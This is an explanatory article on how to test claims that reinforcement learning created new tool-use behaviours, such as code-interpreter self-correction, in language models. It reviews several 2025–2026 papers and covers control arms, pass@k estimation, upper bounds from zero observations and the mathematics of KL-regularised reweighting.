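# Control baselines for claims that reinforcement learning created a new tool-use behavior

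## What a claim of new tool use asserts

Large language models are poorly suited to exact arithmetic, or to supplying facts that postdate their training, when they can only produce text, so developers connect them to tools. A model can write a short program and read its output from a code interpreter, or send a query to a search engine and read the passages it returns. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, a survey by Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), groups the ways of getting a model to use tools into three categories. Developers can prompt a model without changing its weights, fine-tune it on worked examples (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), or use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and training makes the rewarded attempts more probable.

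Papers on RL often report that a tool-use behavior "emerged" in training, meaning that the trained model does it although nobody demonstrated it. This is a causal claim because it credits the RL run with the behavior. Researchers need control baselines to check it. These are comparison models that lack the RL or the tool and otherwise differ as little as possible from the trained model.

### One claim and its rivals

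In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, to solve competition mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. In one transcript from the trained model, the code calls a function it does not define, and the interpreter returns an error. The model then writes that the functions need to be in the same scope and produces a corrected program, which runs. This transcript is Feng and colleagues' evidence for self-correction, which they call emergent because their training data contained no explicit examples of it. They suggest that RL can foster "metacognitive capabilities".

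The transcript shows that the trained model can repair code, but several things other than RL could explain why. The instruction-tuned model may already have repaired code. Before RL, the team also fine-tuned it on long reasoning traces that included code and interpreter outputs, and a model that learns to revise its prose from such traces may also revise its programs. Access to an interpreter could also explain the behavior. A model without one never sees an error message, so its responses to error messages would jump from zero as soon as it was given an interpreter. Finally, by the end of RL, nearly 98% of responses contained code, and the code was almost five times as long as before. More code means more chances of an error, so the number of corrections could rise even if the model was no more likely to correct any given error.

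The first of these rivals is plausible, because other teams have measured repair in models before RL. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) uses a test set of deliberately broken tool calls. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct repaired 0.7% of them in one try and 6.8% within five; after training, it repaired 4.7% and 26.4%. The untrained model did better with five tries than the trained model did with one, but with equal tries the trained model was far ahead. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a coding task in which the model submits a program, reads the unit-test results and revises. They damaged the program partway through and let Qwen3-4B continue from the same damaged state before and after RL. It succeeded 22.9% of the time before RL and 38.5% after. Neither study tested the model used in *ReTool*, so they cannot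 settle that case, but they are a reason not to assume by default that a model lacked a behavior before RL.

### How a tool-use rollout runs

A rollout is one sampled attempt at a problem, including any tool calls and the outputs they return. In *ReTool*, the prompt instructs the model to put code between an opening and a closing tag. When the closing tag appears, the software that runs the model pauses generation, extracts the code, and executes it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the training system. It then adds the output, including any error messages, to the text, and the model continues writing with all the text so far as context. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. A search rollout works the same way, except that the model writes a query instead of code and receives retrieved passages instead of program output.

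Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, write the process compactly. After *k* calls, the rollout is the sequence

s_k = r_1, c_1, o_1, …, r_k, c_k, o_k

where each *r* is a stretch of reasoning in prose, each *c* a piece of code, and each *o* the interpreter's output. The model generates r_k and c_k from the question and s_(k−1). The interpreter generates o_k from c_k alone.

Tool calls are slow, so Li and colleagues cap the number the model can make. An average training step took 118 seconds with no calls, 237 with one and 288 with two. Past the cap, the system ignores further requests and the model has to continue in prose. The cap matters for claims of emergence because a model allowed only one call can write a better program after its first one fails, but can't run it. Whether self-correction helps therefore depends partly on the cap, not just on what the model learned.

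### What outcome-based RL changes

In outcome-based RL, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Feng and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, with no bonus for code that runs. Li and colleagues used the same two values and a common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several rollouts of the same problem and scores each against the others:

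A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

Here R_i is the reward of rollout *i*, and A_i is its advantage. Suppose that 4 of 16 rollouts are correct. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about 1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in correct rollouts more probable and the tokens in incorrect ones less probable. If a correct rollout contains a failed program and its repair, the repair becomes more probable along with everything else in that rollout, useful or not, even though the reward was not for repair itself.

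Training therefore works on what the model samples. If all 16 rollouts for a problem fail, their rewards are identical, every advantage is zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports that RL has limited signal on problems where no sampled response is correct. A behavior has to appear occasionally before a reward can strengthen it, but it can be very rare. Li and colleagues used a batch size of 128 with 16 samples per problem. If the batch size counts problems, each step draws 2,048 rollouts, and a behavior that occurs once in a thousand rollouts would appear about twice per step.

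This is the basis for the view that RL mostly reweights rollouts the model could already produce, making some more probable and others less. *ToolVision* (2026), on visual tools, states that RL can discover new behavior in principle but in practice mainly sharpens behavior that fine-tuning introduced. The mechanics of RL do not prove this view. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so success on easy problems can change its behavior on hard ones, and each update changes what it samples next. After several hundred updates, the model may produce rollouts that it would almost never have produced at the start. How often this happens is an empirical question.

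The interpreter, not the model, writes the tool outputs in a rollout, so developers exclude those tokens from the loss (the quantity that training minimizes). Otherwise the update would push the model to predict the interpreter's output. Li and colleagues say that masking the outputs keeps the model from memorizing particular execution results and makes training more stable. The model still reads the outputs, but RL can change only what the model writes around them, such as the call before an error message and the response after it.

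### Four meanings of "new"

The strongest reading of "new" is that the model never produced the behavior before. To support it, researchers have to give the starting checkpoint (the exact weights from which the RL run began) the same tool and a suitable prompt, sample a great many rollouts, and find no instance. Even this only shows that the rate is low. A sample of thirty rollouts would miss a behavior with a rate of one in a thousand 97% of the time. The result also depends on whether the behavior is defined as a single step or a whole strategy. A model that takes each of ten steps with probability one half will complete all ten in fewer than one rollout in a thousand, so the full strategy can be nearly absent from the starting checkpoint even when every step is common.

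A more modest claim is that the behavior was rare and became common. To support it, researchers need to measure the behavior rate (the share of rollouts that show the behavior) before and after RL, under the same prompt and sampling settings. Li and colleagues found that the share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 training steps. The model already wrote code in 40% of responses at the start, so RL did not introduce code writing. For error repair, the rate per error is more informative than the rate per rollout, since a model that makes more errors has more to repair.

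Training may also have made an existing behavior useful, which counting its occurrences cannot reveal. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. They concluded that the model, which could already search, improved mainly in how it integrated the retrieved passages, and much less in what it searched for. To detect such a change, researchers compare how often the behavior leads to a correct answer before and after training. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, do this for a tool that crops and enlarges images. They separate how often the model calls the tool from how often a call succeeds, and warn that more calls without more success may reflect only a bias towards calling.

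Finally, a paper may claim that the trained model solves problems it did not solve before. Accuracy alone cannot establish this. Zhai and colleagues point out that a rise from 30% to 60% could mean that the model learned to solve new problems, or that it became more consistent on problems it already solved occasionally. Researchers distinguish the two with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* independent rollouts solves the problem. This equals accuracy when *k* is 1, and when *k* is large it comes close to measuring whether the model can solve the problem at all. Zhai and colleagues use the term "capability expansion" only when the RL model solves a problem that the model before RL cannot solve with any number of attempts. If both can solve it but the RL model does so more reliably, they call the change "efficiency improvement".

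PASS@(k,T) extends pass@k, which allows k attempts at a task, to tool users by adding a limit, T, on the rounds of interaction in each attempt. For example, finding the nationality of a film's director takes two searches, because the second query needs the name returned by the first. A hundred attempts with one search each therefore can't substitute for one attempt with two searches.

### The arms of a full design

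A study designed to cover all four meanings would have five arms and record both the behavior rate and pass@k in each.

| Arm | Training given to the starting checkpoint | Tool at test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint without the tool | None | No |
| Starting checkpoint with the tool (prompted control) | None | Yes |
| SFT checkpoint with the tool (SFT control) | Fine-tuning on example rollouts | Yes |
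| RL without the tool (text-only RL control) | RL on the same problems, with the same budget | No |
| RL with the tool | RL with tool calls in the rollouts | Yes |

Six of the pairs are informative:

- Starting checkpoint without the tool, against the prompted control: the effect of tool access and a prompt, with no training.
- Prompted control against RL with the tool: the effect of the RL run on a model that could already call the tool.
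- Prompted control against SFT control: the effect of imitating examples.
- SFT control against RL with the tool: reward against imitation, if both used the same problems.
- Starting checkpoint without the tool, against text-only RL: the effect of RL on reasoning in prose.
- Text-only RL against RL with the tool: the effect of the tool beyond that of more practice on the problems.

The other four pairs change at least two things at once. One of them compares the untrained model without the tool to the RL model with it. The gap is usually large, but readers can infer very little from it about the cause.

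Even the comparison of the two RL arms combines the effect of training with the tool and the effect of having it at test time. Researchers can separate these effects by also testing the tool-trained checkpoint without the tool. Ma and colleagues did this at every checkpoint and found that improvement without the tool accounted for most of the gain.

*ReTool* has several of these arms. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Feng and colleagues report 26.7% for the model before any of their training, 40.0% after text-only RL, 40.9% after fine-tuning with the interpreter available, and 67.0% after RL with the interpreter. The final 26-point gain is hard to attribute to the fine-tuning. Because all four figures are accuracies, they support the claim that RL with an interpreter raised scores, but the claim about self-correction still rests on its transcript. Testing that claim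 would require counting repairs per error in the same arms.

### Which model is the "base"?

*ReTool* uses the label "Base Model" in its results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. This model is neither a pretrained base model, which has had no instruction tuning, SFT or RL, nor the checkpoint where RL started. The team first fine-tuned it on tool-use traces, a step known as a cold start, and then ran RL on the fine-tuned version. When there is a cold start, the fine-tuned model with the tool is the prompted control, and the design needs one more arm for the model before fine-tuning.

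Papers often use "base" loosely. Zhai and colleagues call Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the base, and so does *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), which notes in the same passage that Alibaba had already tuned the model with SFT and with RL from human feedback. Li and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math models without post-training, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) started from Qwen3-4B-Base. Comparing the trained model with its starting checkpoint shows what the RL run did, while comparing it with the pretrained base model shows the combined effect of all later training, including instruction tuning that may have covered the tool in question. For this reason, Ma and colleagues chose one model whose developers had trained it on the crop-and-zoom tool before release (Qwen3-VL) and one whose developers had not (Qwen2.5-VL).

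A pretrained base model can also have tool-use habits before RL. At the start of the *ToRL* run, 40% of a base model's responses contained code, under a prompt that requests programs. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) describes reasoning in code as an existing habit of Qwen2.5-7B and reports that rewards for correct answers seem to steer the model towards prose. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct almost never wrote code in its reasoning on the two tasks checked, before or after RL. The prompt format can also make a pretrained model look weaker than it is. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), the official chat template, the standard wrapper for a conversation, sharply lowers the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A researcher who uses scores under that template as the baseline for a model trained with RL will count recovery from an unsuitable format as something the model learned.

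## What published emergence claims report and omit

Papers that report emergent tool use mostly support the claim with training curves and transcripts. A training curve plots some quantity, such as the share of responses that contain code, against the number of RL steps. A transcript reproduces one rollout in which the trained model did something notable. Both come from the same arm of the experiment, RL with the tool, so they don't show what the starting checkpoint would have done with the same tool or what RL would have done without it.

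Six papers from 2025 report training open models from Alibaba's Qwen family, so other researchers could run most of the comparisons that the papers omit.

### What a curve of code use shows

A rising curve, such as the increase in code use from 40% to 80% in the *ToRL* run, is good evidence that the rate changed. Whether the behavior was absent before RL depends on where the curve starts. The first batch of rollouts, at step 0, comes from the starting checkpoint before any update, so every RL run includes a prompted control with the same tool and prompt, without a separate experiment. If the curve starts well above zero, the model already had the behavior, and the claim still needs to explain why it became more common.

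Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) report an even higher starting share in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from the same series as the *ToRL* models, over 85% of responses contained code from the early stages of training, with more than one program per response on average, and the share later approached 100%. They suggest that mathematics models like this one can write code fairly reliably from the outset because their pretraining included a lot of it. The gap between 40% and 85% for such closely related models is a reason not to read too much into any single starting value. The two teams used different prompts, and "early stages" may mean a few updates after step 0.

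In *Agent RL Scaling Law*, Mai, Xu and colleagues (2025) used RL to train pretrained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems with a Python interpreter and no worked examples of tool use. They describe the resulting code execution as "spontaneous". Code use consistently fell and then rose during training, which they attribute to the model first struggling to write usable code and then learning how useful the tool is. Since code use fell at first, the pretrained models must have written some code before RL, but the paper's text doesn't give the starting share.

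The rise did not happen in every run either. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a cap of two tool calls, RL ended with a "code ratio" of 0.073 and average accuracy of 10.3%, slightly below the 10.6% of a run without the tool. With a cap of four, the ratio was 2.161 and accuracy was 16.3%. Mai and colleagues do not define the ratio, but it is probably the number of programs per response, since it exceeds 1. They list one run per setting, so the lower cap may have caused the worse result, or that run may have been unlucky. Either way, a curve from a successful run does not show what RL with a tool usually produces.

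A rising tool-use curve can also come from something other than the reward for correct answers. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a general training framework, *VERLTOOL*, and tried it on six tasks. When they trained a model to research questions on the web, its tool calls increased dramatically. They attribute this to the task, since search results contain too much information for a model to memorize. That may be right, but in this task they also added 0.1 to the reward of any rollout that called a tool, so the curve can't show how much of the increase came from the usefulness of searching and how much came from the bonus.

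Their database task had no such bonus. The model had to write a query in SQL, the standard database language, and could run drafts before submitting. After several dozen training steps, it ran far fewer drafts. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to anticipate the results of simple queries and no longer needed to check them. If so, the model improved partly by using the tool less, and a plot of calls per response would show this as a loss of tool use.

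Jiang and colleagues gave a vision model tools for zooming into pictures and selecting video frames. When they rewarded only accuracy, the model's tool use fell to zero within a few RL steps. To prevent this, they added what they call a curiosity reward. When fewer than 30% of the responses to a question used a tool, each response that did use one earned a bonus of up to about 0.15. They conclude that models "do not spontaneously develop effective tool-use capabilities" without suitable rewards and initialization.

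On V* Bench, a test of visual search, the untrained model scored 70.4% without tools, the accuracy-only run reached 78.8%, and the run with the bonus reached 82.7%. So about two thirds of the total gain also appeared in the run where the model stopped using the tools. A reader who saw only the final score and the rising curve from the successful run would probably credit the tools with the whole gain.

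Some papers draw conclusions about the model's reasoning from such curves. In the *ToRL* run, a growing share of the programs ran successfully, and a growing share came before the final answer instead of after it. Li and colleagues read this as the model identifying ineffective code and cutting it back, "an emerging form of metacognition about tool utility". Outcome-based RL would produce the same curves by making rollouts with useful programs more probable, whether or not the model identifies ineffective code. Feng and colleagues found that code appeared earlier in the response during the *ReTool* run, and say that the model learned when to call the tool. The earlier average position shows that the model called the tool sooner, but showing that the timing was better would require varying it and measuring the effect on accuracy.

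The *ReTool* curves begin after the cold start, so they show only later changes, such as the fall in average response length from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000.

### Self-correction in transcripts

Self-correction is the most common claim in these papers after code use itself, and the evidence for it is thinner. For *ReTool*, the evidence is the transcript with the undefined function, along with the paper's statement that no training example explicitly showed such a repair. The appendix reproduces the prompt that Feng and colleagues used to turn prose reasoning into fine-tuning traces with code. Its instructions were to replace manual calculations with code and leave everything else unchanged, including failed attempts. The traces may have contained few broken programs, but by design they kept the mistakes and restarts in the original reasoning.

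A second transcript in the same paper, an example of prose reasoning from before RL, supports the same conclusion. It includes the lines "Wait, no. Let me recompute each equation properly," so the habit of stopping and redoing faulty work already existed before RL. Applying that habit to an interpreter's error message could still be new, but that is a narrower claim than the emergence of self-correction, and a single transcript from after training can't establish it.

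Li and colleagues print two transcripts from late in training. In one, the model's program fails with a type error, and the model writes a version that runs. In the other, the model reasons in prose about which of 12 numbered balls a player holds and reaches an impossible answer that includes ball 13. It then writes a program to check, gets a different answer, and adopts it. Li and colleagues say that such behaviors emerge "without explicit instruction". The model was not told to check its answers or repair its programs, but the prompt did ask it to combine reasoning with programs.

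The first of these transcripts shows two programs running, although the *ToRL* runs allowed only one tool call per response by default. It presumably comes from a run with a higher cap, but Li and colleagues do not say which one. Their best-known result, 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, came from the default setting, so running repaired code can't have contributed to it.

Jiang and colleagues list self-correction, iterative refinement and strategic tool selection among the behaviors that emerged in their runs. They refer the reader to four transcripts in the appendix, for questions they drew at random from the benchmarks. Random selection is better practice than picking the most impressive case. None of the four transcripts contains an error that the model repairs. In the mathematics example, the model writes a prose argument that a function must be zero everywhere, then a program that sets a variable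 to zero and prints it. The output matches the argument but does not test it. In the search example, the model looks up a man's favorite boxer and then the boxer's birth name. This sequence of queries is sensible, but the question nearly determines it. Jiang and colleagues also mention debugging strategies in software engineering, but the appendix has no transcript for these.

Bai and colleagues came close to counting repairs instead of showing examples of them. They sampled 960 responses from their trained model to two years of AIME problems and checked which programs ran.

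| | Correct responses (345) | Incorrect responses (615) |
|---|---|---|
| Every program ran | 60.6% | 36.0% |
| At least one program failed | 39.4% | 64.0% |
| The last program ran | 65.5% | 40.2% |

Subtracting the first row from the third gives the number of responses in which an earlier program failed and the last one worked, about 17 correct and 26 incorrect. Some 530 responses contained a failed program, so the trained model recovered in about 8% of them. This figure is rough because some of the 43 may contain a new program instead of a repair, and the subtraction misses repairs followed by a later failure. Bai and colleagues argue that error messages can help by forcing the model to revise its code. But of the roughly 136 correct responses with a failed program, about 119 ended on a program that did not run. In most of these cases the model must have found the answer some other way.

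Mai and colleagues similarly report that more than 90% of the correct responses that used code ran only one program, even when the cap allowed more. A completed repair requires at least two executions, one that fails and a later one that works, so fewer than 10% of those responses could contain one.

Both results suggest that repair is fairly rare even after RL. They also show why a transcript is weak evidence of novelty. If the starting checkpoint repaired an error in 1% of its rollouts, a batch of 2,048 would contain about 20 examples, more than enough for an appendix. The table above would support the claim if it had two more columns for the starting checkpoint. Bai and colleagues had already sampled that model with the interpreter for another experiment, so the count would have taken little extra work.

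### Word clouds as evidence of tool selection

Feng and colleagues also claim that "adaptive tool selection" emerged in the *ReTool* run. The model had only one tool, the code interpreter, so the claim is about the variety of purposes for which it wrote code. They had another language model, Doubao-1.5-pro, label the main purpose of each program, kept the purposes that occurred more than once, and drew one word cloud for the model before RL and one for the model after. Calculation and verification dominate, and the later cloud is more diverse. They take the difference as a sign of metacognitive development.

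The word clouds are better evidence than a transcript because they compare the model before and after RL. But the number of correct programs the model wrote on the test problems rose from about 1,000 to 5,000 during training. If the word clouds drew on the same outputs, the second covered about five times as many programs, so a rare purpose was more likely to appear twice. A purpose that accounts for one program in a thousand, both before and after RL, would appear at least twice among 1,000 programs about 26% of the time, and among 5,000 programs about 96% of the time. The cloud would therefore become more diverse even if RL had not changed the mix of purposes. Using an equal number of programs from each checkpoint would remove the problem.

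### The controls that the teams ran

Most of the papers include controls, most commonly text-only RL. In the *ToRL* comparison, RL without the tool scored 14 percentage points lower on the 2024 AIME, or about four of its 30 problems. *ReTool* took more care than most to make the comparison fair, giving the text-only model its own cold start on prose traces and training it for 1,080 steps, against 400 for the model with the interpreter. On the 2025 AIME, the text-only model scored 36.7%, compared with 34.5% for the cold-start model with the interpreter and 49.3% for *ReTool*. But both papers compared only accuracy, not the behaviors they call emergent.

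Mai and colleagues are the exception. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model by RL in prose only, then tested it with the interpreter available. Its code ratio was 0.143, compared with 3.490 for a model trained with the same algorithm and problems but with the interpreter. Average accuracy was 22.7% without interpreter training and 31.0% with it. This is the best evidence in the six papers that practice with the tool, rather than RL in general, made code use common.

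The comparison still has two weaknesses. The first model could make at most four calls at test time, while the second could make 20. More seriously, text-only RL may have reduced the model's initial habit of writing code. *Mirage or Method?* reports that Qwen2.5-7B has this habit and drifts towards prose when rewarded for correct answers. Measuring the model's code ratio before RL would show whether tool RL raised code use, text-only RL lowered it, or both.

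Instead of that figure, Mai and colleagues report how often two related models wrote code when they had the interpreter. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so in 0% of responses, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct in 95%, and their own trained model in 89%. RL appears to have created the behavior if the trained model is compared with the first of these, but not if it is compared with the second. Neither is the checkpoint from which their run began, and the large gap between them shows that a related model is a poor substitute for that checkpoint.

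Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, did test their actual starting checkpoint with the tool. They skipped the cold start, and they credit this with letting the model discover varied patterns of reasoning such as self-correction and cross-validation (checking a result by a second method). Their results table gives accuracy averaged over 32 samples per problem:

| Model | Test | Untrained, no tool | Untrained, with tool | After RL with tool |
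|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 51.9 | 18.0 | 88.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | 4.2 | 7.1 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MATH500 | 43.1 | 37.0 | 92.9 |

Some of the large gains after RL probably came from recovering from a poor setup. Giving the 7B model an interpreter cut its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, by almost two thirds. The interpreter can't have made the model worse at mathematics, so the model probably could not follow the multi-turn format. The text-only baseline of 22.1% on the 2024 AIME is a more demanding comparison for the trained model's 50.5%.

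The training procedure also involved more than RL with a tool. Xue and colleagues found that, without further measures, training over several turns was unstable and did not even match the text-only baseline. They fixed this by discarding every rollout that had a turn with neither a complete code block nor a final answer. Because this filter selected for well-formed tool use, it weakens the claim that the behavior came only from the reward for correct answers.

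Bai and colleagues ran a prompted control with many samples per problem. They compared pass@k for the base model and the RL model, each with and without code execution, on four sets of competition problems. At large *k*, the base model with a suitable prompt and an interpreter scored highest of the four configurations. They conclude that code execution extends what a model can solve, and their evidence suggests that this gain comes from the interpreter, not from RL. As with the other controls, they scored only answers, so we don't know whether the base model also revised failed programs before reaching them.

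Jiang and colleagues report prompted controls for two of their six tasks. On GAIA, a web research benchmark, untrained Qwen3-8B scored 20.4% without tools and 23.3% with ReAct, a prompting scheme that alternates between reasoning and tool calls. After RL it scored 32.0%. In software engineering, the same model scored 10.4% before RL and 19.5% after, both times with the R2E-Gym scaffold (the software that supplies the prompt and tools). With the OpenHands scaffold, the untrained model scored only 3.6%. Using that score as the baseline would have made the gain from RL look nearly twice as large.

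For questions that a model can answer from Wikipedia, Jiang and colleagues' table has no result for the untrained model with a search engine. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B, answering from memory, averaged 18.1% over seven datasets. Search-R1, an earlier system trained by RL to query a search engine, averaged 35.0% or 43.1% depending on the algorithm, and Jiang and colleagues' own model reached 45.9%. These gaps therefore combine the effect of training with that of access to the search engine.

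| Paper | Behavior rate at step 0 | Prompted control | Prompted control sampled many times | Cold-start checkpoint | Separate SFT control | Text-only RL control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Code writing | Not found | Not found | No cold start | Not found | Accuracy |
| Feng and colleagues | Code writing, after the cold start | Accuracy (the cold-start checkpoint) | Not found | Accuracy | Not found | Accuracy |
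| Mai and colleagues | Code writing | Related models only: accuracy and code writing | Not found | No cold start | Not found | Accuracy and code writing |
| Xue and colleagues | Not found | Accuracy | Not found | No cold start | Not found | Accuracy |
| Bai and colleagues | Code writing, early in training | Accuracy | Accuracy | No cold start | Not found | Other teams' models: accuracy |
| Jiang and colleagues | Number of tool calls | Accuracy, in two of six tasks | Not found | Not found | Not found | Other teams' models: accuracy |

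"Not found" doesn't mean "not done", since a team may have run a comparison and left it out of the paper. The entries for behavior at step 0 all concern how often the model called the tool. Four of the six papers list self-correction as an emergent behavior, but none of the controls includes a count of repaired errors or of answers the model checked by a second method.

Published accounts can conflict about which checkpoint a run started from, so a table entry may be unreliable. Xue and colleagues list instruction-tuned mathematics models as the starting point for both *ToRL* and *ReTool*. According to the teams that trained them, *ToRL* started from mathematics models without post-training, and *ReTool* from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Jiang and colleagues say in their results that their database model started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, but their appendix lists the general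 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This discrepancy affects how to interpret a prompted control for that run, because a model with extra training on code may know much more SQL.

### Models whose starting checkpoint is closed

Readers can check a claim about an open model by downloading the starting checkpoint, giving it an interpreter, and counting how often it already shows the behavior. They can't do this with the leading commercial models. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it said it had used reinforcement learning to train both models to use tools and to reason about when to use them. This statement attributes a behavior to RL, as the academic papers do, but OpenAI has not released the weights of either model or of the checkpoints that preceded RL, so outsiders have only the company's account of the training.

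Researchers can still study the finished model through a programming interface. They can supply an interpreter, give the model broken programs, and measure how often it repairs them. They can also remove the tool, change the prompt, or limit the number of calls. Such tests can support a claim that the model repairs a certain share of its errors, or that it does so only when the prompt suggests it. They can't show that RL caused the behavior, because they include no baseline model for comparison.

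An older model from the same company may not be a good substitute for the missing side of the comparison, because a new release may differ from its predecessor in pretraining data, size and fine-tuning as well as in RL. Even models of the same family and size can differ widely, as with the two Qwen models that wrote code in 0% and 95% of responses. Releasing the final model's weights only partly solves the problem. Li and colleagues note that Alibaba's team applied RL to mathematics models that it had already fine-tuned, and disclosed little about how. Anyone can compare the released base and instruct models, but the difference between them includes the effects of fine-tuning as well as RL.

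A laboratory could supply some of the missing baseline data without publishing weights, either by reporting how often the behavior occurred in the first batch of its RL run or by letting an outside evaluator sample the starting checkpoint with agreed prompts. If it alternated between fine-tuning and RL over several rounds, it would also have to specify which round the claim is about, because each round starts from a different checkpoint.

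## The mathematics of sampling the base model many times

Counts from repeated sampling of a starting checkpoint are easy to misread, as two short calculations show. A behavior that never appears in 64 rollouts may still occur at a rate of one in fifty. A behavior may also become nearly three times as common after RL solely because of how often it already occurred in correct rollouts.

### Estimating pass@k

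The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k rollouts of each problem and check whether any is correct. This gives only a 0 or a 1 per problem, so the result varies a lot from one run to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed a steadier method. They draw n rollouts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

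pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k rollouts that contain no correct one. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

Suppose that 2 of 10 rollouts are correct and k is 3. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 56 contain no correct rollout, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. A shortcut is to compute 1 − 0.8³ from the observed accuracy of 20%, which gives 49%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. It is too low on average, and the error grows when successes are rare and k is close to n. With one success in 64 rollouts and k = 64, the shortcut gives 63%, while counting groups gives 100%.

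That 100% also shows the risk of setting k equal to n, since the result then depends on whether even one rollout happened to succeed. Chen and colleagues drew 200 rollouts for k up to 100. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the formula requires n to be reasonably large relative to k and every rollout to be an independent draw from the same model with the same prompt. The paper criticizes evaluations that treat the test cases of one program as separate attempts. Treating each tool call in a rollout as a separate attempt would be a similar mistake, because later calls depend on what earlier ones returned.

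### Counting a behavior instead of an answer

The formula works for any property that a rollout either has or lacks. If b of the n rollouts show a behavior, the probability that it appears at least once in k rollouts is 1 − C(n−b, k)/C(n, k). For example, if 3 of 200 rollouts contain a repaired program, the behavior rate is 1.5%, and a set of 64 rollouts would contain at least one repair about 69% of the time.

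Researchers must settle the definition before they count and apply it unchanged to both checkpoints. They can make it stricter, for instance by counting only rollouts in which the model repaired a program and then answered correctly. For error repair, n should include only the rollouts in which an error occurred. The formula should use the rollout as its unit, even if the paper also reports repairs per error, because errors within a rollout are not independent. A model that uses a library incorrectly will probably make the same mistake again.

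### What zero sightings prove

Suppose that a behavior appears in none of n rollouts. If its true rate is p, the probability of this outcome is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is roughly 3/n. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a study of how RL changes which problems reasoning models can solve, applies it to success rates.

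| Rollouts with no sighting | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of missing a behavior with a rate of 1% | Chance of missing one with a rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% | 53% | 94% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 7.6% | 77% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 0.003% | 36% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% | practically none | 0.03% |

The top row matters because 64 rollouts is a realistic number for agents. Zhai and colleagues define capability expansion in a way that allows unlimited attempts, but they measured it with 64. If the starting checkpoint solves a problem 1% of the time and the RL checkpoint solves it 5% of the time, the starting checkpoint fails all 64 attempts with probability 53%, and the RL checkpoint succeeds at least once with probability 96%. The problem would therefore count as newly solvable about half the time, even though the starting checkpoint could already solve it.

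Pooling rollouts over many problems tightens the bound only on the average rate. If a behavior is absent from 64 rollouts on each of 100 problems, its average rate is below about 0.05%. But the rate could still be over 4% on one problem and zero on the other 99, which is plausible for a technique that suits one kind of problem.

An RL run also draws far more samples than most evaluations do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports training runs with 1,024 rollouts per step. Even if the weights never changed, a behavior with a rate of one in 10,000 would turn up about ten times in the first hundred steps, but a test of the starting checkpoint with 1,024 rollouts would miss it 90% of the time. A claim that RL created a behavior, rather than found it among its own samples, therefore needs a baseline sample closer in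 size to the number of training rollouts.

### Reweighting in its ideal form

The idea that RL "only reweights" has an exact version. Many RL methods subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the model near its starting point. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For one problem, let q(y) be the probability that the starting checkpoint produces rollout y, π(y) the probability after training, and R(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximize

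J(π) = E_π[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ q)

where E_π is the average over rollouts from the trained model. Now define a new distribution

π\*(y) = q(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

in which Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the optimum is π\*. Wu and colleagues prove the same result, writing β for the quantity called 1/β here.

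If a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, every correct rollout gains the same factor exp(1/β) relative to every incorrect one. The odds of success, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, therefore rise by exactly that factor. With the rewards of 1 and −1 used for *ToRL* and *ReTool*, the factor would be exp(2/β). At 1/β = 10 and rewards of 1 and 0, the factor is about 22,000:

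| Success rate at the start | Success rate at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99.96% |
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 0.001% | 18% |
| 0.0001% | 2.2% |

Pure reweighting can therefore raise a success rate from one in a thousand to near-certainty. It can also make a practically unsolvable problem solvable at any ordinary sampling budget, so newly solved problems are not in themselves evidence against reweighting. Wu and colleagues make this point about their own version of the formula.

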